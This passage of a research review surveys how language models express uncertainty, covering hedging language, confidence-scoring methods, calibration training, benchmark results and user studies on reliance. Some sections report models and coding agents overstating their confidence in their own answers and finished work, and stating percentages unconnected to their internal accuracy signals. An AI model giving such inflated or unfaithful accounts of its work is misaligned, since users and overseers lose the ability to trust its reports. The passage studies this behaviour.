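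This explains why models answer when they should say "I don't know", but it explains less convincingly why they don't hedge. Many graders would mark "I think it was 1961" as right if the year is right, so a hedge wouldn't lower the model's score. Such tests don't reward hedging, but something else, such as raters' preferences, would have to discourage it.

### Whether a model can be committed to a claim

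On the commitment account, people believe confident speakers partly because those speakers would lose credibility if they were wrong. A language model faces no such risk when it uses words of commitment such as "definitely", and it usually gets no signal when a user stops trusting it.

One reply is that training can serve the same purpose as reputation. A human speaker who loses credibility is more careful next time, and a model penalized in training is less likely to repeat what led to the penalty. Developers, unlike models, have a reputation to protect, which gives them a motive to impose such penalties. Kalai and colleagues want tests for models to state in their instructions how they penalize errors, as India's JEE and some other exams for people already do.

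Their scoring rule offers a choice only between answering and saying "I don't know", so it wouldn't teach a model when to write "probably". For that, the penalty has to depend on how decisive the answer sounds. One option is to deduct the square of the gap between decisiveness and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model has a 70% chance of being right, the expected penalty for each choice of wording is

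$$0.7(1-D)^2 + 0.3D^2$$

The penalty is 0.30 if the model sounds certain, 0.25 if its wording conveys 50% confidence and 0.21 if it conveys 70%, which is the lowest penalty possible. Training a model this way would reward it for sounding as confident as it should be.

Such a penalty could be more consistent than the one people face, since Collins and Hahn's participants judged a source almost as harshly for a hedged error as for an unhedged one. But training can penalise only the errors that a grader detects, and a model may not be as cautious on subjects where nobody could check its answers. Users also sometimes prefer confident answers, so commercial pressure can work against the penalty.

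Training could therefore make a model's confidence informative, which is what a listener mainly needs from commitment, but it wouldn't make the model answerable for a mistake in the way a doctor is. Any apology or compensation would have to come from a person or company. Listeners often know roughly what a doctor stands to lose, but they can't see how a developer penalised a model's errors, so they need test results to know whether the model's "definitely" deserves more trust than its "probably".

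### How readers interpret hedges

A hedge that matches a model's confidence can still mislead readers if they take it to mean a different probability. Ulmer and colleagues report that people use and understand "possible" to mean probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%.

Tao and colleagues found that people interpreted hedges in widely different ways. They collected ratings of 10,000 uncertain answers written by GPT-5, Grok-3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Five people who had passed a basic attention check rated the confidence of each answer from 0 to 100. The researchers then identified the raters who had followed the instructions most carefully, and kept only ratings within one standard deviation of those raters' average for the intended level of confidence. Of the 50,000 ratings, 12,762 remained. About 34,000 would have remained if everyone had read the hedges as the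 careful raters did and the ratings had followed a bell curve.

Some of the discarded ratings were clearly careless, such as a score of 100 for a refusal to answer. Others may have come from attentive readers who understood the words differently, and the filter can't distinguish them from careless raters. The filtered ratings therefore make readers seem to agree more than they do. A developer who chose hedges based on the filtered ratings would satisfy the typical careful rater but might mislead many users.

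A single reader may also give a hedge a range of meanings. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages for the lowest and highest confidence that a hedged answer might convey. The average gap ranged from 22 points in Italian to 29 in Hindi, and some readers' ranges for the same answer didn't overlap. Italian and Hindi speakers rated the least confident expressions higher, while Japanese speakers rated the most confident ones lower. Each language had at most ten raters, and GPT-5 mini wrote the expressions in each language, so these differences may come from its phrasing as well as from the readers.

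#### Reliance across languages

Rathi and colleagues studied how models hedge, and whether people act on those hedges, in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. They gave GPT-4o and two Llama models examples of confident and hesitant answers, then asked them roughly 7,500 multiple-choice questions in each language. GPT-4o used weak expressions such as "I think" in 59% of its Japanese answers, and strong ones such as "I'm certain" in 80% of its Mandarin answers. Linguists have found similar differences among human speakers, although the examples given to the models came from native speakers and may have contributed to the pattern.

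GPT-4o was slightly more reliable when it used strong expressions. Those answers were wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin, compared with about 19% and 24% for all its answers. The Llama models were about equally accurate whether their wording was weak or strong.

The researchers showed bilingual speakers difficult geography questions with only the opening of a model's reply, such as "I think it's...", and asked them to choose between relying on the answer and looking it up themselves. Participants were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than on one in English, so the extra hedging in Japanese did not better protect them from wrong answers.

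This may be a sensible way to read Japanese hedges if "I think" comes before most right answers too. But it means a developer can't make a model safer in Japanese simply by having it hedge more.

Rathi and colleagues also note that people rely on plain answers even more than on answers that express certainty. Models mostly write plain answers unless asked to hedge, so they convey high confidence by default.

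### Whether models should hedge as people do

Ulmer and colleagues argue that models should communicate uncertainty partly by imitating people, which they call anthropomimetic uncertainty, because users already know how to interpret human hedges and words fit naturally into a conversation. Most of the 53 publications they reviewed, all from 2022 or later, relied on prompting and asked models only for numbers, which Ulmer and colleagues think misses much of how people express doubt. They also tested five commercial models and found that hedging depended heavily on the topic and the conversation so far. The models sometimes used strong and weak expressions perfectly, but sometimes sounded more certain when they were wrong.

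Ulmer and colleagues argue, in part, that a hedge has no fixed meaning. People take "possible" to indicate a higher probability when it refers to deafness than when it refers to insomnia, even if the two conditions are equally common. A medical chatbot that always used "possible" for 42% would therefore alarm some patients more than intended. Ulmer and colleagues want developers to allow for such effects, adapt hedges to the user and study more languages.

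One objection to imitating human hedging is that people also hedge for reasons unrelated to doubt. Ulmer and colleagues explain that people hedge more when they speak to someone of higher status and when a mistake would have serious consequences. A model that copied the first habit would sound less sure when the user claimed to be a professor, even though it was just as likely to be right, so its hedges would be a worse guide to its errors. Ulmer and colleagues ask only for a degree of imitation, so a developer could follow human conventions about what hedges mean without copying human politeness. In practice, a model that learns from ordinary conversation will learn both.

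When a model expresses doubt as a person would, users may also misunderstand where the doubt comes from. "I'm trying to remember, but I think it was 1961" suggests that the model searched its memory, which it may not have done. Rathi and colleagues cite research in which people relied more on systems that seemed human, so a hedge that makes a chatbot sound more human could partly offset the caution it is meant to encourage. A plainer sentence, such as "this answer varies when I repeat the question", would avoid this, but readers are less used to interpreting it.

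A model can also express its confidence in numbers instead of words. According to Ulmer and colleagues, speakers tend to prefer giving estimates in words, while listeners tend to prefer receiving them as numbers. "65%" leaves less room for disagreement than "possible", but it can suggest more precision than the model's estimate has.

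## How confidence scores are obtained and how accurate they are

A confidence score helps a user only if it predicts whether the answer is right. Researchers have four main ways to get one from a language model. The first two need the model's token probabilities, which most commercial services don't provide.

### Four methods

#### Token probabilities for the answer options

The simplest method works on multiple-choice questions. The input is a question with its options and an instruction to reply with one letter. The researcher takes the model's probabilities for the valid letters, rescales them to add up to 1, and uses the highest as the confidence:

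$$c = \frac{\max_k p_k}{\sum_j p_j}$$

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.54 to option A, 0.18 to B, and 0.09 each to C and D, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other tokens. The model answers A, and its confidence is A's share of the four options' total probability, 0.54/0.90, or 60%. Obtaining this score takes only one run of the model.

The method fails on open questions, which have no list of options to rescale. A common substitute is the average probability of the tokens in the answer, but predictable wording raises this average even when the answer is wrong. For example, a model might answer "The largest desert on Earth is the Sahara," which is false because Antarctica is larger. The first seven words mostly repeat the question, so each might have a probability of 99%. If "Sahara" has a probability of 40%, the average is still 92%.

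#### Asking the model whether its answer is true

Here the input is the question, the model's own answer and a follow-up question asking whether that answer is true. The researcher compares the probabilities of the two possible replies:

$$c = \frac{p_{\text{yes}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

If "yes" has a probability of 0.72 and "no" 0.08, the confidence is 0.72 divided by 0.80, or 90%. The follow-up turns an open question into one with two options, so the wording of the original answer matters less. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) cites 2022 research by Kadavath and colleagues in which token probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions.

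This method requires a second run, in which the model processes its answer but generates only one word. The check is weak because the model relies on the same knowledge that produced the answer. If its training text often described the Sahara as the largest desert, it will probably reply "yes".

#### Sampling repeatedly

The third method needs only the question, which the researcher asks the model several times. For open questions, a person or another model then groups the answers that mean the same thing, such as "the Sahara" and "It's the Sahara Desert". The confidence is the size of the largest group divided by the total number of answers. Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and grouping them takes additional work.

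The table shows what might happen with two questions.

| Question | Ten sampled answers | Confidence | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the largest desert on Earth? | The Sahara (9), Antarctica (1) | 90% | No |
| What was the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation? | Ten different titles | 10% | No |

The counts are invented, but Kalai and colleagues did get three different wrong titles when they asked a chatbot the second question. Sampling reveals guesses because they vary between answers, but it doesn't reveal a mistake the model repeats, such as the one about the Sahara.

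In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) had a small model, Gemma 3 4B, answer 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. It was right all ten times on 48% of them and never right on 36%. The failures probably included both scattered guesses and repeated mistakes, but the counts don't separate them. Cacioli reports an AUC of 0.999 for sampling, which would make it almost perfect at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, that score is based on how many samples matched the answer key, so users can't compute it for a question whose answer they don't know.

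#### Asking for a percentage

The last method is to ask the model to give its confidence as a percentage along with its answer. This is the easiest method for an ordinary user because it works with any chatbot, requires no calculation and uses only a few extra tokens. But the model may give nearly the same number every time. In Cacioli's main test, Gemma 3 4B stated near-maximum confidence in 98% of its answers and got 57% of them right. The AUC of its percentages was 0.55, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

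### Comparing the methods in seven languages

Terranova and colleagues compared confidence scores from option probabilities, agreement over ten samples, stated percentages and hedges. They tested 23 versions of open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 four-option questions in each of seven languages: English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Chinese and Hindi. They turned each hedge into a number by looking up the most similar phrases that native speakers had rated.

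Option probabilities had the best calibration and discrimination. Sampling came second overall, followed by hedges, and stated percentages had the worst calibration. The stated percentages tended to be multiples of five and were sometimes below 25% for the option the model had chosen. That makes little sense with four options, because the most likely one must have a probability of at least 25%.

Asking models to express doubt also seemed to make their internal confidence less well calibrated. The average expected calibration error (ECE) of their option probabilities was 0.11 when they replied only with a letter and 0.28 when they had to add a hedge.

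The advantage of token probabilities disappeared when Terranova and colleagues removed the answer options. They put 500 questions in each language to five models, which answered only about a quarter correctly. The average token probability had an ECE of 0.54, compared with 0.49 for hedges. The AUCs were 0.55 and 0.56, so neither measure would have helped a user find the errors. The researchers did not test sampling or percentages on these open-ended questions.

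Calibration was best in English, although its lead over French could be due to chance. The models also answered more questions correctly in English, which explains part of the difference, but language still predicted calibration error after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A developer who tests confidence scores only in English will tend to overestimate how well they work in a language such as Japanese.

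#### Opposite effects of instruction tuning

Instruction tuning is the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. In Terranova and colleagues' tests, it generally improved discrimination but worsened calibration for option probabilities and sampling. It improved calibration for percentages and hedges.

The first result is possible because the two properties are separate. For example, a base model might have 75% confidence in one group of answers and 55% in another, and be right exactly that often. After tuning, it might have 98% confidence in a group that is right 80% of the time and 70% in a group that is right half the time. The groups are now further apart, but both confidence levels are too high. Percentages and hedges improve after tuning because a base model often doesn't follow the instruction to give one in the required form.

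These effects may also explain why researchers disagree about which method is best. Cacioli cites a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues which found that chat models' stated confidence could be better calibrated than their token probabilities. Terranova and colleagues' comparison includes base models, which have well-calibrated probabilities but are bad at stating percentages, so its ranking of the methods may not hold for every chatbot.

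### How a model arrives at a percentage

A model might work out its confidence when someone asks for it, or reuse an assessment it formed while answering. Kumaran and colleagues tested these possibilities by changing a model's activations, the numbers each layer computes for each token. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. The request for a confidence rating came after the answer, so the activations at the line break between them could not depend on the request.

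Adding an activation pattern typical of high confidence at that line break raised the model's later rating, and adding one typical of low confidence lowered it. The same change one token later had no effect. Copying activations at the line break from a question with a low rating into one with a high rating lowered the second question's rating, even though the question and its answer stayed the same.

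They then blocked the step that produces the rating from drawing directly on the question and answer. This changed the rating in about 10% of cases, no more than in a control test. Blocking access to the line break changed it in about 21%. The model therefore seems to retrieve a stored assessment rather than re-examine its answer. But most ratings did not change even then, so the information must also reach that step by other routes.

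The stored assessment contains more than token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Despite this extra information, the ratings were no more accurate than the average token probability of these short answers, with an AUC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

#### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

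Miao and Ungar reported in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (March 2026) that a model's activations encode its accuracy and its stated confidence in nearly unrelated directions. They studied three families of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each model, they trained two linear probes, which are weighted sums of the activations. One predicted how often the model would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts, and the other predicted the confidence it would state as a percentage.

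The weights of each probe form a vector, $u$ or $v$, and the cosine similarity shows how far the two point the same way:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, it stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Yet the first probe's output correlated well with the model's actual accuracy, at 0.80. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model contains good information about its accuracy but does not use it when stating a percentage.

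The low similarity is less striking than it sounds, because activations have thousands of dimensions and two random directions in such a space are almost always nearly perpendicular. The two probes also used different prompts, one asking only for an answer and the other only for a confidence rating.

A second comparison used the same prompt for both the accuracy and confidence directions. Their similarity reached 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same reply. The second result matters more to users, who normally get the answer and the percentage together. The two directions can't always be opposed, however, because Gemma's ratings did separate right answers from wrong ones in Kumaran and colleagues' tests.

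Miao and Ungar also showed that a model's stated confidence can change while its knowledge stays the same. They shifted the activations of Mistral-7B along the confidence direction, which lowered its average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 65% to 23% or raised it to 99%. They then used the first probe to estimate accuracy and shifted the stated confidence towards that estimate, which improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. This correction requires access to the activations, so it is a remedy for developers.

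### Self-knowledge or learned phrasing

A model might write "95% confident" only because training made the phrase likely. The preference for round numbers and Gemma 3 4B's near-constant confidence both fit this explanation. But it can't be the full explanation for the larger Gemma model, whose rating depended on an assessment it had made of the particular answer before it was asked for a rating. Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether this is introspection in a stronger sense.

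One reason for doubt is that a model may judge its own answer without monitoring itself, just as a teacher can see that an exam answer looks wrong without knowing anything about the pupil's mind. In the main experiments, the researchers supplied the model's earlier answer in the prompt. This produces the same activations at the line break as if the model had just written the answer, so the experiments can't distinguish self-monitoring from judging the answer as a teacher would.

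A better test would measure whether a model predicts its own errors more accurately than an equally knowledgeable model does when shown the same question and answer. In a similar comparison by Jameson and colleagues, people were better than observers at predicting what they themselves would recognise.

A listener who only wants to know whether one answer is right may not care which explanation is correct. The explanation matters more when the questions change, because if a model has only learned which kinds of question go with high percentages, its percentages could be inaccurate on new kinds.

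### Training models to state honest percentages

Developers can score a model's stated confidence during training and reward good scores. They usually use the Brier score, $(p - y)^2$, where $p$ is the stated confidence, $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a lower score is better. The squared penalty for hedges in the previous section follows the same rule.

The Brier score rewards honesty because of how it behaves on average. If an answer has a chance $q$ of being right, the expected score is

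$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The last term doesn't depend on what the model states, and the term before it is zero only when $p$ equals $q$. The best policy is therefore to state the true chance. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

Squaring the distance between $p$ and $y$ is essential, because a penalty equal to the distance itself would train the model to exaggerate its confidence. If an answer had a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% would incur an average penalty of 0.42, while stating 100% would incur only 0.30.

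A training method called RLCR combines the Brier score with a reward for being right. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the reward as $y - (p - y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $p$ is the model's stated confidence. If the model's chance of being right is $q$ and it states that chance honestly, its average reward is $q - q(1-q) = q^2$. This increases with $q$, so the reward doesn't favor a worse answer whose chance of being right is easier to state.

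#### Results of training

Training of this kind has worked for agents, models that carry out a task in many steps. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes an agent that estimated its chance of eventual success at every step in ALFWorld, a simulated household. Training with proper scoring rules reduced its ECE from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing its success rate. The trained agent could predict from its first step which tasks it would fail. It had more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, which suggests it had learned more about which tasks were hard than about how to monitor its own progress.

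Wang and colleagues found a similar limit when they trained the reasoning model Qwen3-8B with RLCR on mathematics problems. Its ECE fell but its AUC did not rise. Before training, this model and two others stated less than 50% confidence in fewer than 5% of their responses. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model produces, so a model that almost never gives 30% confidence has little chance to learn when 30% would be right. It shifts between a few high numbers until its average confidence is about right. After training, the model's success rate was 39.1% lower on a hard test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

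One solution, CalibSFT, first trains the model on examples with confidence levels spread over the whole range. The target for each example is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the outcome of that attempt, counted as 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If the model solves a problem 60% of the time, its right answers get a target of 80% and its wrong ones 30%. The average target is still 60%, but the model is also trained to give some attempts more confidence than others. Across 16 tests and five methods of reinforcement learning, this first step improved calibration and discrimination while accuracy stayed similar.

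Cacioli's experiment also shows that a model needs training examples with low confidence. The preregistered plan was to train Gemma 3 4B on its own sampling results, using only questions where its most common answer was right. Almost every confidence target was therefore high, and the AUC fell from 0.55 to 0.51. When Cacioli included the other questions, the AUC rose to 0.77. A model trained on the same targets in shuffled order scored 0.50, so the gain did not come from practice with the format.

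The second model stated only two confidence levels, 5% and 95%. It was right 22% of the time when it stated 5% and 77% when it stated 95%, so a low score was a useful warning of a likely error, but the percentages did not match its actual accuracy. Its accuracy on trivia questions was also 7.5 percentage points lower than before training. Cacioli tried this version only after seeing the first one fail, and the result needs replication.

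### Calibration of frontier models

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) tests the confidence percentages that 15 commercial models give on 200 unpublished four-option questions. Some questions require calculation or spatial reasoning, and others require facts that a model is unlikely to have learned, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a *Harry Potter* book or the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The table shows some of the Brier scores.

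| Source of the answers | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| One human volunteer | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 0.141 |
| Guessing at random and always stating 25% | 0.188 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models did worse than guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence each time. The larger model in a family usually did better, but newer models did not always do well. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did poorly even though it was among Google's most recent models.

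Brier scores also depend on how many questions a model gets right, so the ranking doesn't measure calibration alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% correctly. If it had stated 82.7% every time, its score would have been 0.143, and the percentages it gave improved on this by 0.040. The volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, got 70.5% right. Stating 70.5% every time would have scored 0.208, and the volunteer's percentages improved on this by 0.103. By this calculation, the volunteer was much better than the model at knowing which answers to doubt, although one person can't represent people in general.

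Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, reports the stated confidence and accuracy of some newer models on questions about charts. GPT-5.6 Sol stated 98% confidence on average and was right 97% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was equally accurate but stated 89% confidence on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 98% but was right 84% of the time. These averages show whether a model is overconfident on such questions, but not whether it is less confident in the answers it gets wrong.

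### Unfamiliar questions

A model can't rely on having seen the solution to an open problem in mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unproved conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model estimated its chance of success on each and then tried to prove or disprove them all. The researchers removed problems that were unclear, already solved or badly stated, which left 87.

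| Stated chance | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

The model gave itself an average 62% chance of settling each open conjecture, which implied that it would settle about 54, but it settled nine. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% every time.

Part of this overconfidence comes from how the model chose the conjectures. Anyone who estimates their chances on many problems will be too optimistic about some and too pessimistic about others. If they keep only the problems with high estimates, they will keep many that they were too optimistic about. The model might have been less overconfident if someone else had chosen the conjectures.

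The estimates were still useful for ranking problems. Their AUC was 0.71, and the model solved 4 of the 17 problems it gave itself at least a 75% chance of solving, compared with 5 of the other 70. But with only nine successes, the AUC is very uncertain. A standard approximation gives a 95% range from about 0.52, which is close to guessing, to 0.91.

### Long answers

A percentage attached to a long answer is ambiguous because it could refer to each claim or to the whole answer. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims, each with a 95% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. A model could reasonably report either 95% or 36%, and a reader who saw 95% might assume that the whole answer was almost certainly correct.

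Sampling has the same difficulty, because two long answers rarely agree on everything. Yona and colleagues, whose measure of faithful calibration the previous section described, avoid this by estimating confidence for each claim separately. Separate estimates also help when only part of an answer is accurate. Sánchez describes a case in which Claude Fable 5 combined accurate tables of numbers with invented explanations. A single score for the whole answer would not have shown a reader which parts to check.

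### Tasks with many steps

Tasks with many steps give a model more chances to fail. Sánchez had models answer financial questions by searching a folder of documents. When the folder held only the relevant documents, all six models correctly answered every question that required two linked look-ups, but only 55% to 86% of those that required five. Sánchez reports that the models stated about the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. Several of the study's conclusions depend on how the grading program marked the answers.

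Agents are also overconfident when they write software. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) covers 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a test that requires substantial changes to existing programs. After the work was complete, agents based on three companies' models estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model family | Average estimate | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 73% | 35% |
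| Gemini | 77% | 22% |
| Claude | 61% | 27% |

Before starting, the Gemini agent's confidence averaged 99%, so its estimates could barely distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. All three agents were best calibrated when told to review the finished work adversarially, but they were still overconfident.

An agent's confidence estimates don't always become more accurate as it works through a task. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), they improved somewhat. Halfway through long tasks, agents stated 77% confidence on average, though only 31% of the attempts succeeded. By the end, average confidence had fallen to 65% and the ECE had fallen from 0.46 to 0.34. But *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked through programming tasks. Their confidence rose even on tasks they went on to fail, though more slowly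 than on those they completed.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that an agent that has already chosen an action tends to justify it rather than criticise it. It also reports that agents' confidence scores are useful for ranking, but should be corrected against actual results before anyone reads them as probabilities.

Such a correction has to be based on results from similar tasks. A stated confidence of 62% corresponded to about a 10% success rate on Khaitan and colleagues' conjectures, while GPT-5.6 Sol's 98% on chart questions needed almost no correction. For a new kind of task, a user therefore can't know how much to discount the percentage until someone has checked a fair number of results on that kind of task.

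## Whether showing uncertainty improves users' judgements

Showing users how sure a model is could make their trust better calibrated, help them detect errors or improve their final decisions.

Showing uncertainty can improve users' trust calibration, error detection or decisions without improving all three. Users whose trust is well calibrated may still not know which answers to doubt. A signal that marks the answers that are probably wrong lets them detect errors, but users who have no other answer to give will make the same decisions as before.

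*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how users scrutinise chatbots' answers, similarly separates trust (an attitude) from reliance (a choice). It also notes that records of real conversations show what users write next, but mostly not what they believe or decide. The evidence on all three outcomes therefore comes mainly from controlled experiments.

### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

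Steyvers and colleagues also tested whether different wording would help readers judge how likely an answer was to be right. Their two experiments involved 301 people and used answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. All three models are now several generations old, so their accuracy is a poor guide to that of current chatbots, but how people read their answers is still of interest.

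In the first experiment, 122 people saw ordinary explanations. In the second, 179 people saw explanations in nine styles, each combining a statement that the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" with a long justification, a short one or none. The researchers rotated these styles across the questions, regardless of how confident the model was.

People's confidence rose with each step from "not sure" to "sure", and also with the length of the answer. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, while answers with only a statement of certainty had about nine. The AUC of people's confidence was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the statement, so the extra words made people more confident without helping them detect errors.

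The researchers then asked what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence, which they had estimated from token probabilities. They simulated this after the experiment by keeping only the trials where the two matched. For GPT-3.5, they kept a "not sure" explanation if the model's confidence was at most 65%, a "somewhat sure" one if it was between 65% and 75%, and a "sure" one if it was above 75%.

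| Measure and model | Model's internal confidence | Readers, ordinary explanations | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| AUC, PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| AUC, GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |
| ECE, GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| ECE, PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| ECE, GPT-4o | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |

Matched wording improved both calibration and error detection. It closed about one-third to two-thirds of the gap in AUC between readers and the model. Much of the information readers lacked was therefore missing from the ordinary explanations, and readers could use it once the wording conveyed it.

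However, no participant used a system whose wording matched its confidence. Each saw many hedges unrelated to the model's confidence, and people might rely more on a chatbot's hedges if they found them informative. The researchers also chose the confidence thresholds that gave the best results on the same data, which overstates the method's benefit. But even averaged over all the thresholds they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUC (0.649) and ECE (0.203) were better than with ordinary explanations.

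The instruction to sound unsure sometimes changed both the tone and the content of an explanation. One short explanation expressed doubt about GPT-3.5's correct answer to a physics question and then endorsed a different option. Readers may have reacted to such contradictions as well as to the hedges.

Matched wording did not make participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. It helped them recognise which of the model's answers were doubtful, but they didn't know enough to replace those with better ones.

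### When users have nothing better to offer

Displayed confidence scores produced the same pattern before chatbots were common. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict whether individuals in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made each prediction from eight facts about the person, such as age and occupation, then chose between it and the prediction of a conventional machine-learning model. Some also saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people.

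Participants who saw this score chose the model's prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, while those who didn't chose it about equally often at every confidence level. Seeing the score therefore made participants more selective about when to trust the model, but it did not make final predictions more accurate.

The model was right 75% of the time and participants 65%. Participants were less accurate than the model even when its confidence was low, because the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for them. Distrusting the model in those cases therefore did not help.

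Let $s$ be the share of answers with a low score, $p$ the model's accuracy on them and $h$ the user's own accuracy on the same questions. Overruling the model whenever its score is low changes the user's overall accuracy by

$$s(h - p)$$

For example, suppose a fifth of the answers have low scores and the model is right on 55% of those. A layperson who would be right on 45% of them loses 2 percentage points of overall accuracy by overruling the model, while a specialist who would be right on 75% gains 4. Overruling helps only if the user does better than the model on these particular questions, and being good at the subject in general is not enough.

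Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants such an advantage by withholding one fact, marital status, from the model. This made no clear difference, but the model was only one percentage point less accurate without that fact, so participants had little to gain from knowing it. Each of the eight versions of the experiment also had only nine participants, too few to detect a modest benefit.

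Some people also keep their own answer when the model's is probably better, and a score can't improve their decisions if they have already stopped considering the model's answer. In the visual-puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, participants learned that the model had been right about 76% of the time, but they still got only about half of the puzzles right after seeing its answers. For each extra point of confidence in their own answer, their odds of adopting a conflicting answer from the model fell by about 42%.

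### Hedges when users can look things up

Users who lack knowledge can often look it up. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source. Three groups also saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, presented as those of a fictional search assistant. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw the answers without hedges. For the other two, a randomly chosen half of the answers began with a hedge, which was personal ("I'm not sure, but...") for one group and impersonal ("It's not clear, but...") for the other.

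| Group | Same answer as the AI | Right overall | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| Personal hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

Personal hedges raised accuracy by 9 percentage points, almost entirely because people accepted fewer wrong answers. The smaller gain from impersonal hedges could be due to chance. People without the AI were still the most accurate. They reported relying on their own internet search for 93% of the questions, compared with 19% in the group whose AI answers had no hedges.

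Final decisions improved here even though the researchers had placed hedges on right and wrong answers alike, so the hedges could not show where the errors were. Instead, they made people more careful. In the group with personal hedges, participants reported searching the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others.

More care was bound to help when the AI was wrong half the time, but it can do harm when a model is usually right. In the group with impersonal hedges, a hedge lowered participants' accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1% when the AI was right and raised it from 32.8% to 48.0% when the AI was wrong. If the AI's chance of being wrong is $e$, the hedge helps on average only if

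$$15.2\,e > 11.7\,(1-e)$$

which means that $e$ must be above about 43%. The same calculation for personal hedges gives a figure between a quarter and a third. These estimates come from an exploratory analysis and are imprecise, but they suggest that a model which is right 90% of the time should hedge selectively.

Hedging also made participants less willing to use the assistant in future. Those who saw personal hedges rated their willingness at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for those who saw no hedges. One complained that the assistant was "very non-committal". A company could therefore lose users by adding such hedges, even though they make users more accurate.

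#### Which words to use

The choice of phrase can determine whether people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested many such phrases in a simulated trivia task. People relied on the answer 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". They relied on it 68% of the time after "I would answer it's", which contains no word for certainty. The hedges in the medical experiment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because each came with an explanation and links that made the answer seem well founded.

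In a 2025 study using the word game Codenames, Xu, Song and Lee found that a medium level of expressed uncertainty did better than a high or low level on all their measures, however accurate the model was. Hedging every answer can't help a user find the wrong ones, so an advantage that doesn't depend on accuracy must come from something else, such as how people react to the tone. The finding therefore doesn't show that a chatbot should always sound moderately unsure. Xu and colleagues recommend putting accuracy first, especially on difficult tasks.

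### When an answer is worth checking

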